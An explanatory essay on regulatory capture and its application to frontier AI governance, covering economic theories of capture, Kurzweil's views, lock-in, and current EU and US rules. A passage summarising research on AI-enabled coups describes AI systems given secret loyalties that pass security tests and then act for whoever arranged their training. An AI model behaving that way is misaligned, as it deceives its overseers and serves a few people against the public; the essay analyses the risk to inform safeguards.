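# Regulatory capture and control over the rules for AI

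## What is regulatory capture, and how can anyone tell it has happened?

Regulatory capture happens when a special interest deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The special interest is usually the regulated industry, but it can also be a trade union or a campaign group. Scholars developed the idea by studying American railways, truckers, airlines and banks. It now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because governments have begun to write rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and for frontier developers, the companies that train those models.

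Some critics say the leading AI developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. Others say the industry wants hardly any rules, and some suspect governments of wanting the power for themselves. Each of these accusations is easy to make and could be true of some rule. To judge whether one is sound, a reader needs to know how capture works and what would count as proof of it.

### How capture differs from bribery and lobbying

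Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out the conditions for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a multidisciplinary collection of studies. The redirection must be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision does not qualify. It can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it. The interest group must have intended the redirection and acted to bring it about. A regulator who moves toward an industry's view unprompted has made a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but has not been captured.

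Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, which buys a particular decision, is illegal, and requires an explicit agreement that both sides must keep secret. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why a company might prefer the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry those posts oversee. Officials would not see a hidden payment to a colleague, but they can see a lenient former regulator get a well-paid job and infer that leniency can be rewarded, without anyone proposing a deal. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) adds other means of influence: friendships, campaign money for politicians who have influence over the agency, and a company's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. A company can also threaten a lawsuit or a political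 fight, which may make an official back down even if they would like to serve the public.

Capture is one possible outcome of lobbying. A company can also lobby hard and lose, or win a change that leaves everyone better off. Suppose engineers from a regulated company show an agency that its proposed safety test misses the hazard, and suggest a test that finds it. If the agency adopts their test, the company gets what it asked for and the rule improves. This is honest persuasion, and an agency that refused to listen would do its job worse. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and that whether a close relationship serves or undermines the public is an empirical question.

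Persuasion is harder to distinguish from capture when it works because officials hear only one side. Officials who meet the same companies every week can come to share their vocabulary and their sense of what is reasonable, perhaps without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak named this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but apply the same test as they do to any other claim of capture. The companies must have set out to shape the climate of opinion for private gain, and the public must have lost by it.

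### Why small groups beat large ones

The theory starts by asking why voters in a democracy do not get rid of a rule that harms most of them. The usual answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups will organise when each member has a lot at stake, but large groups mostly will not when each member has little at stake.

Suppose a rule moves $600 million a year from 100 million people to four companies, so that each person loses $6 and each company gains $150 million. Suppose also that a year of professional lobbying for the rule costs $3 million. It would be worthwhile for any one of the companies to pay the whole bill alone, even with a one-in-ten chance of success, because a tenth of $150 million is $15 million. The public could match that budget with three cents from each person, but somebody would have to collect the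 money, and a person who gave nothing would recover the same $6 as a person who gave, which economists call the free-rider problem. Most people will never even learn that the rule exists, because finding out would take more than $6 worth of their time.

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), turned this reasoning into a theory of what governments do. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) In return for regulation, an industry offers votes and resources, the two things a political party needs. A politician who turns down ten industries will face ten well-funded campaigns to elect a more cooperative successor, and cannot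 win office on the combined support of everyone who opposed an oil quota, an airport subsidy and an unnecessary navy shipyard.

In return, the industry gets to use the state's power to compel. Stigler listed four uses of it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter makers would like the government to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He thought cash was usually the least attractive, because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share. By his figures, limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. The refiners preferred the quotas because they did not have to share them with new refiners. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power will seek barriers to entry, which are costs or requirements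 that fall harder on new competitors than on incumbents, the companies already in the market.

Stigler's evidence was suggestive but fairly thin. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He predicted stricter limits where railway hauls were short, and so most exposed to trucks, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and the roads were good. The pattern held, and his three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a legislature that cared only about its highways would also have let heavier trucks onto better roads, so part of the fit doesn't support his theory. He conceded that his results on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists were not robust. He also found limits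 on what the strongest companies could get. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms also have votes and sympathetic politicians.

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), explained why even a regulator who cares only about political support will leave consumers something. Let support M fall as the price p rises and grow as the industry's profit π rises, with profit itself depending on the price. The regulator picks the price at which no small change would add support:

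∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0

The first term is negative because a higher price angers consumers, so the second must be positive. This means profit would still rise if the regulator set a slightly higher price, so the regulated price is below the one a monopolist would choose. At the top of the profit curve, cutting the price by a cent costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases its customers, so a vote-seeking regulator makes the cut. In Peltzman's version, officials arbitrate between interests, and business does not always win. A benefit to consumers therefore does not rule out industry influence.

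### What the agency sees and the legislature does not

Olson and Stigler explain who will try to influence the rules. They say less about how an agency with a public mandate comes to serve a company, and why the legislature doesn't stop it. Laffont and Tirole base their answer on information asymmetry. The regulated company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator knows more than the legislature.

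In their model, a company has either high or low costs, and only the company knows which. A legislature that cannot tell must pay enough to keep a high-cost company running. A low-cost company can then pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. The legislature therefore employs an agency with the time and expertise to investigate. The agency sometimes discovers the company's costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found and report that the search failed. When the agency has found low costs, an honest report would eliminate the company's rent, so the company will offer the agency up to the full rent to stay silent.

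Favours lose value on the way. A dinner or a job offer may be worth less to the official than it costs the company, and a bribe carries legal risk. Write 1 + λ for what the company must spend to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. The legislature prevents the deal if

(1 + λ) × (agency's income for reporting the truth − its income for reporting nothing) ≥ the company's rent

Suppose the rent is $50 million and each $1 of favour costs the company $1.25. The company can deliver at most $40 million in favours ($50 million ÷ 1.25), so a truthful report must earn the agency at least $40 million more than silence. If stricter ethics laws raised the cost of each $1 of favour to $2, that difference would need to be only $25 million.

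Legislatures do not hand out rewards like that, but in the model they can also reduce the company's rent. If the rent falls to $20 million, the necessary reward drops to $16 million at the original cost of favours. The legislature can reduce the rent by moving the company's contract closer to simple reimbursement of costs, but this gives the company less reason to be efficient, at the public's expense. In the published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole also conclude that an interest group has more power when it wants regulation to be inefficient. This is because the agency's discretion consists in hiding information, which is worth buying only for a group that gains from the legislature's ignorance.

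When the agency finds nothing, the company keeps its rent without having to offer anyone anything, so an understaffed agency can produce the same result as a corrupted one. This matters for any technology that outsiders understand poorly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which applies Stigler's argument to AI policy, lists gaps in expertise among the routes to capture that need no corruption. Laffont and Tirole admit that their model has an obvious weakness, which is that it assumes a legislature that wants what is best for society, although interest groups influence legislators too.

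### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The standard historical case is American aviation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler observed in 1971 that the Board had not let any new trunk line, a major long-distance carrier, into the market since 1938. Air travel had grown enormously in those decades, so a shortage of passengers can hardly explain this. At a Senate hearing in February 1975, Donald Baker, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, blamed the Board's broad discretion. He said regulatory agencies in general had used such discretion in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate.

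Three years later Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which phased out the Board's control over routes and fares, and the Board then closed. By Olson's logic this should have been difficult, because the airlines had large, concentrated stakes in their protection and each passenger had only a small one. The protection ended anyway, which is good evidence that such arrangements can end and counts against reading Stigler's "as a rule" as "always". The case offers less guidance when the public's complaint is that rules are too weak, because abolishing an agency can remove rules that keep competitors out but does nothing to strengthen weak ones.

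Carpenter and Moss think the Board is probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but they add that evidence of the industry's own intent and action "remains elusive." Officials could have kept newcomers out without any prompting from the industry if they sincerely believed that unrestrained competition would ruin the airlines.

### Degrees of capture and the standard of proof

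Stigler and many of his followers treated an agency as either captured or not, with deregulation as the cure. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Imagine a safety rule that would bring the public a net benefit of $10 billion a year if nobody interfered with it. If industry pressure reduces the benefit to $3 billion, capture is weak, because the rule is worse than it should be but still worth having. If the pressure turns the benefit into a loss of $2 billion, capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it completely. The test is the rule's effect on the public, not anyone's motives, so a rule that officials wrote purely to please an industry would still count as weakly captured if people were better off with it than without it.

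Capture can also work by removing, delaying or weakening rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it accounts for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades. One of their examples is federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides or blocks state law on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Deregulation is no cure for this kind of capture. Carpenter and Moss also suspect that companies find it easier to unite behind weaker rules, which lower costs for all of them, than behind barriers to entry, which help some companies and hurt others. They add that the charge of capture is harder to sustain when elected representatives openly repeal a rule than when an agency quietly stops enforcing one.

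To establish any of this, they ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the special interest;
- intent and action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Much famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had recently created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since. It shows what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, but it can't show whether the commission went on to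 behave that way.

An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator, yet the most common shortcut for detecting capture is to look at who gained. Stigler openly defended this approach, holding that analysts should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A rule can favour an industry because officials made a mistake, by coincidence, or as a by-product of something the public wanted. American drug regulation is an example of such a by-product. The Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large firms bear the cost far more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that rules like this can be good for health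 on balance but bad for competition. The advantage to large firms does not show that they engineered the rule, or that patients would be better off without it.

An industry's approval of a rule doesn't prove capture either. A frontier developer that endorses a testing requirement may expect it to burden smaller rivals, may be trying to prevent something stricter, or may already do the tests and think everyone should. Only further evidence, such as what the company asked legislators to add or remove, can distinguish these reasons.

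Companies seldom write down that they mean to bend a rule against the public, and Carpenter and Moss concede that by insisting on intent, they may miss real cases. They accept this risk because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, especially where the company and regulator dealt in private.

### Do people apply the theory too freely?

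Many scholars of regulation think so. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes capture as a "rather undisciplined political idea." An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article. The first is overclaiming, and the essay uses his most famous sentence as the example.

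AI policy already has examples of this habit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that existing general law on fraud, contracts and negligence can handle AI, and that legislatures should rarely write statutes for particular technologies. One of his reasons is capture. The benefits of a badly designed technology law are concentrated and its costs are spread thinly, so the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. This warning is sound, and Olson's arithmetic supports it. But by the same arithmetic, large companies will also work to prevent or weaken laws that would cost them money. The same incentive can lead to a slanted statute or to no statute, so it does not by itself favour either one.

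The empirical evidence is mixed, and it covers some areas better than others. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities. It considers a much wider range of mechanisms than Stigler did, including revolving doors, coercive pressure and lobbying with information, and a study that supports one of them does not necessarily support the rest. Findings about electricity or telephone companies also may not apply to AI, where the product changes within months and the agencies are new. Chicago Booth notes that critics of the revolving door long relied more on anecdote than on data, though researchers have begun to measure how many people move between agencies and industry and how this affects regulators' decisions.

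Close studies of particular agencies have found weaker industry control than Stigler described. The case studies that Carpenter and Moss collected, from drug regulation to transport, show that industry had real but incomplete influence, which courts, procedures and rival groups helped to limit. In the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, but nobody has yet counted the cases.

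## Would control over AI rules give control over the future?

Some people think far more is at stake in regulating AI than the fares and freight at issue with airlines and trucking, and that whoever controls AI regulation will control the future of civilisation. They sometimes associate this idea with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist at Google who has predicted since 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029. In his essays and interviews, he argues more modestly for good governance, and some of what he says counts against the stronger claim.

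### Kurzweil on governance

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, argues that the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve human governance and social institutions. Besides regulation, he relies on the advance of ethical ideals, which he credits with a long decline in violence, and on markets, which he expects to reward AI that solves people's problems. He thinks it is very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability usefully, because the basic idea behind general intelligence is so broad. He expects early regulation to contain mistakes, and he thinks the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn and adapt.

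This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first people to write the rules will control the future, because someone who wants policymakers to keep learning expects them to replace their first rules.

Kurzweil wants law to play a part. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations conversation, he offered biotechnology as a model. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Kurzweil said that lawmakers had since turned many such guidelines into law, and that this should be the goal for AI too. He rejected both banning the technology and slowing it down. But the people who wrote the 1975 guidelines were largely the scientists who would have to follow them, so the model doesn't resolve the concern about regulatory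 capture.

Kurzweil took a similar position in 2023, when an open letter called on AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he had not signed because the criterion was too vague, and because companies or countries that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused. He thought more tailored measures could address the signers' concerns.

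Kurzweil's theory of technological progress also suggests that regulators would have less control over the future than the strong claim requires. He holds that the amount of computing a dollar can buy grows exponentially, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression is visible on his graph. If a world war did not change that trend, a licensing law probably won't either. But the graph only tracks the price of computing, and regulation could affect who owns the computers and what they may do with them without changing that price.

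Kurzweil ends the essay by calling for AI's powers to be "broadly distributed", so that the technology serves everyone's values and not only those of a few. Honigmann's Spectator review quotes the sentence from the book with "equally" in place of "broadly", which sets a much higher bar. Kurzweil seems to expect technology to do much of the distributing. According to the automated transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his talks on LifeArchitect.ai, a podcast host asked him in October 2024 whether AI would centralise power, and he answered that it was "democratizing". In March 2025 he told a conference in Barcelona that, for a small subscription fee, anyone could now use systems that only governments once had. He also acknowledged that superpowers could use AI to control people.

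A subscription gives people access to AI but very little control over it. The company that sells it decides what the model will refuse to do and can change the model or close the account. People get more control if they can download a model and run it themselves. But in la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), Kurzweil worried about smaller language models that individuals or groups develop "without adequate controls". Yet he had told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that open-source data and algorithms were generally a good idea. A law strict enough to stop those small models would leave fewer people in control of AI, and Kurzweil doesn't explain how to resolve this conflict in either the essay or the interview.

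Diplomatic Courier's hostile review, *AI futurist runs amok*, says Kurzweil "certainly doesn't understand politics". That is too harsh, since he warns that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But the criticism has some merit, because distributing AI broadly requires someone with power to do it, and the people who hold that power may not want to give it up.

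### The strong claim as an argument

The strong claim deserves a proper argument, whoever first made it. A defender could put it like this:

1. AI will decide which countries and companies hold economic and military power.
2. Rules will decide who may build AI and who may use it.
3. The first rules will be very hard to reverse.
4. Therefore, whoever writes the first rules will gain lasting influence over the future.

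The conclusion depends on all three premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The argument also applies no matter who writes the rules. If a company drafts the text that a legislature adopts, the company gains the influence, which is why capture would matter so much if the argument were sound.

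### Will AI decide who holds power?

Kurzweil accepts something close to this premise. He writes that superintelligent AI could be a decisive advantage in warfare and bring tremendous economic benefits. Governments already act as if they expect a military edge from AI, though they could be wrong. As of 2024, he notes, every major military power except China had declined to endorse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and China later clarified that it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

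AI could also make a country richer and better armed without giving any small group much power, if many organisations could build it. But the cost of training suggests that few can build the best systems. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

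Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, described an extreme version of this trend in an interview with Rodriguez. He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. Since all copies of a model share the same values, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. This is a conjecture about systems that can replace most human workers and officials, and it assumes that nobody else catches up.

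Repeating a given training run gets cheaper every year. By Kurzweil's figures, the price of a given amount of computation halves annually. If that continued for five years, and the cost of a frontier training run kept growing about 2.4 times a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million to repeat, while a new frontier run would cost about $8 billion. A few companies may therefore hold the lead for a long time without keeping any particular capability to themselves. So the premise is plausible for whoever is ahead at a given moment, and how much it matters depends on what they can do with a lead of a few years.

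### Do rules decide who may build and use AI?

Inside a well-governed country, rules can control how AI is developed and used. A legislature can require a licence to train models above a certain size, forbid certain uses, or hold developers liable for harm. It can enforce these rules with fines and prison sentences, which no company can impose. As Stigler argued about older industries, control over entry is one of the most valuable things a state can give.

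The same legislature has no authority over a laboratory abroad, and Kurzweil's objection to the pause applies here. If a strict law pushes developers to move abroad, the legislature will lose authority over them. A large market gives a government some protection against this. A company that wants European customers must follow European law wherever its engineers work, and it may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to maintain several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It works less well on armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can use AI without selling anything.

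Open-weight models are another problem for the premise. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download them and run the model. A government can punish a company for publishing weights and a user for misusing them, but it cannot recall the copies, so rules about publication have to work beforehand. Theft can have the same effect. Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI labs had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated their companies already and could take what it wanted. This secondhand account of a private suspicion does not prove that anyone has stolen a leading model, but if someone did, a licensing law would do little to control who used it.

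Hardware is easier to control than software. Advanced AI chips can't be copied like files, a small number of factories make them, and a training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The rule affected what Chinese companies could build, although smugglers have got some chips past the controls.

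The example also shows why control of chips may matter more than control of law. The rule had force abroad because foreign chipmakers depended on American designs and equipment. Identical rules from a country without that leverage would have achieved nothing. A law over something scarce gives the country that passes it real power, but only until others learn to make the scarce thing themselves.

Even within its borders, a government may struggle to enforce a rule about what an AI system decides. Kurzweil points out that the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a program that far surpassed them, even if the program explained its moves. He expects the same of most decisions by a superintelligent AI. Regulators would then face a worse version of the information asymmetry that Laffont and Tirole described, because the company might not understand its product either.

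### How hard are early rules to reverse?

Kurzweil's essay includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among its examples of progress on AI governance. He writes that the order closely reflects two principles from a 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, on explaining the failures and judicial decisions of AI systems. If he is right about the connection, a group of researchers and company staff helped shape federal policy by writing their principles down early. Similar wording doesn't prove the connection, since the White House could have arrived at the same ideas by other routes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it.

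An executive order is unusually easy to undo because another president can revoke it with a signature. A statute usually lasts longer because its opponents need a majority in the legislature to repeal it. Courts can also strike down part of a law and leave the rest. The US Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down those provisions the following year. Another part of the act, known as Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It was still in force nearly three decades later and had shaped the business models of companies that did not exist when Congress passed it.

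Section 230 is good evidence for the strong claim, because legislators made a choice about a young technology and much of an industry grew up around it. The companies that benefited then had the money and the motive to defend it, as Olson's argument about concentrated interests would predict. An early AI rule could last for the same reason if it created a similar group of beneficiaries. A licensing scheme would do this almost by design, since each new licence reduces the value of the existing ones.

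But beneficiaries can't always preserve the rules that favor them. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines for forty years before Congress ended that protection. The biotechnology rules that Kurzweil admires changed faster. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its research funding, then relaxed them within a few years as scientists became less worried about accidents. Some early rules last, but setting rules early doesn't guarantee that they will.

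Some writers think advanced AI could change this through lock-in, meaning that an arrangement becomes so hard to undo that it lasts for a very long time. For a rule to shape the distant future, its chance of ending in any year must stay close to zero. If that chance is a constant *p*, the rule's chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rule with a 10 percent annual chance of repeal has about a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty years. If the annual chance is 0.1 percent, the rule has a 98 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand.

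Political arrangements change because rulers die, their successors want different things, officials reinterpret their instructions, and enemies invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI able to do everything humans can do would remove many of these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its founding goals in many places and check the copies for errors. It could use AI systems that don't age or change their values to interpret and enforce those goals. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

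The condition at the end of that sentence matters more for the strong claim than the millions of years. On this account, lock-in requires overwhelming power to resist challengers and AI systems that reliably do what their founders intended. Someone who wrote an early AI law would have neither, so a legislature, court or foreign rival could still change the outcome, and the annual chance of change would remain fairly high.

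### Taking power without writing the rules

A group that wanted lasting control might not seek it through regulation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always required soldiers to obey and civil servants to keep the state running, so a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. AI could remove this protection because, as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans.

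Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could openly order that human staff be replaced with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their systems. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then, once deployed, act on behalf of the person who arranged their training. Leaders could also keep the best models for themselves and use the models' superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design to become more powerful than anyone who might stop them.

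Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence for all this is an argument about future systems. The historical part of the argument is sound, because many coups have failed when troops or officials would not go along. The predictions about AI are less certain. Replacing an army would take years and be hard to hide, so courts, legislatures and rival officers would have time to react. A secret loyalty would have to survive repeated testing and retraining, and stay hidden from curious engineers working on the system. These obstacles are weakest where one project is far ahead of the others and few people inside it know what its best model can do.

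Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's analysis counts partly against the strong claim that control over AI rules would give control over the future, because a coup leader could take control of the future without writing any regulations. But many of the safeguards they recommend are rules, such as audits for secret loyalties, limits on how governments may use AI, and more than one supplier for critical systems. This supports the claim, since someone planning to abuse AI would want those rules to be missing or badly enforced. Corrosive capture, which removes or weakens rules, is therefore at least as worrying as capture that adds rules to keep out competitors.

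### Systems, rules and enforcement

The strong claim treats control over AI as one thing that somebody either has or lacks. It helps to separate three kinds of power:

- **Power over AI systems** lets a company or government decide what the models do and who can use them.
- **Power over the rules** lets legislators and agencies say what those decisions may lawfully be.
- **Power over enforcement** lets someone appoint and fund the inspectors, ignore or obey the courts, and direct the police.

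Different people usually hold these powers, and each can obstruct the others. Suppose a legislature requires developers to let inspectors test every frontier model before release. If only the company understands the model, it can steer the inspectors toward tests that are unlikely to find problems. If the president appoints inspectors who approve everything, or the treasury pays for only five of them, the law will remain in force but do very little.

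Governments can also pressure a developer without passing a law. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* recounts how the US Department of War designated Anthropic's model Claude a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

When power is divided like this, everyone can claim that somebody else has it. Rhodes observed in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (September 2026) that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they cannot stop because of the race with China. Each claim is partly true, but a company that could delay a release on its own, or a government that could pass a law, has reason to understate what it can do.

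In some cases, nobody may have power over the systems. Kokotajlo pointed out that no one can currently decide what values the most capable AIs will have, because researchers have not solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. If that remains true of much more capable systems, neither the people who write the law nor those who own the model will control the future.

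A narrower version of the claim survives these objections. A government that has working courts and inspectors, and either leverage over chips or a large market, can use its rules to influence who builds and sells frontier AI for years, perhaps for decades if those who benefit become strong enough to defend the rules. A company that captures the rules can share that influence. That influence makes AI regulation well worth fighting over, but it is far from control over civilisation.

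The influence lasts only if the people who wrote the rules can also stop others from changing them. To do that, they would need power over the enforcers or over AI systems that could replace the enforcers. This would be concentration of power in the full sense, because a few people could make decisions that bind many, and others could do little to stop them. Writing the rules could help a group gain that power by excluding its rivals or exempting its own projects from inspection. Blocking rules that others proposed could also help, since a developer that no law restrains can decide for itself who gets its most capable model.

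## Who writes and enforces the rules for frontier AI today?

As of December 2026 the United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI, although most of the leading developers are based there. It relies on a voluntary accord, older laws that agencies can apply to AI, and a growing number of state laws. The European Union has a statute and a regulator that can fine developers, but it leaves much of the technical detail to private committees.

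| Rule-maker | Who drafts | Who enforces | Who pays | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission proposes; Parliament and member states amend and adopt | The Commission, through its AI Office | EU budget | EU courts; Parliament and member states, by changing the law |
| European standards bodies | Committees of experts at CEN and CENELEC | Nobody directly; companies use the standards to show that they obey the law | Mostly the experts' employers | The Commission, which can reject a standard or write its own |
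| US federal government | The White House and the companies that signed its accord | Each company polices itself | The companies | Congress, by passing a statute |
| US states | Legislatures and governors | State attorneys general and agencies | Mostly state taxpayers | Courts; Congress, by pre-empting state law |
| Britain | Government and Parliament | Existing regulators, each in its own field | Mostly taxpayers, with industry fees for some regulators | Parliament and the courts |
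| China | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | The same bodies | The state | The Communist Party leadership |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

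National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can take the model off the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line. The Commission can also fine a company, up to a limit of

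maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, while one with €100 million could face €15 million, which is 15 percent of its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

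The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The commissioners who decide whether to fine an American company also negotiate trade with Washington, which gives the US government a way to pressure the regulator that it would not have if the regulator were fully independent.

The Act states its duties broadly, and a code of practice explains how a developer can meet them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

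For high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, technical standards set out in detail how to meet the law's requirements. The Commission asked two private non-profit associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries, which send experts to a joint committee on AI. If the Commission approves a finished standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the law. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance on its own, so most will probably follow it.

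The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies because the work may take years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in January 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9 percent represented civil society. Those proportions don't prove capture, because standards need the knowledge of engineers who build AI systems, and a count of members doesn't show who won the arguments. But deciding how much testing is enough is partly a political choice, and people whose employers will pay for the testing hold more than half the seats. The standards also missed their original deadline in 2025, and until they are finished, companies will be less sure what the law requires of them.

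### The federal government of the United States

The nearest thing to a federal rulebook is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered agencies to use for AI in general.) According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

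- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, and its text only suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. One company could therefore hire a much stricter auditor than another, and both would still comply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press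 ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

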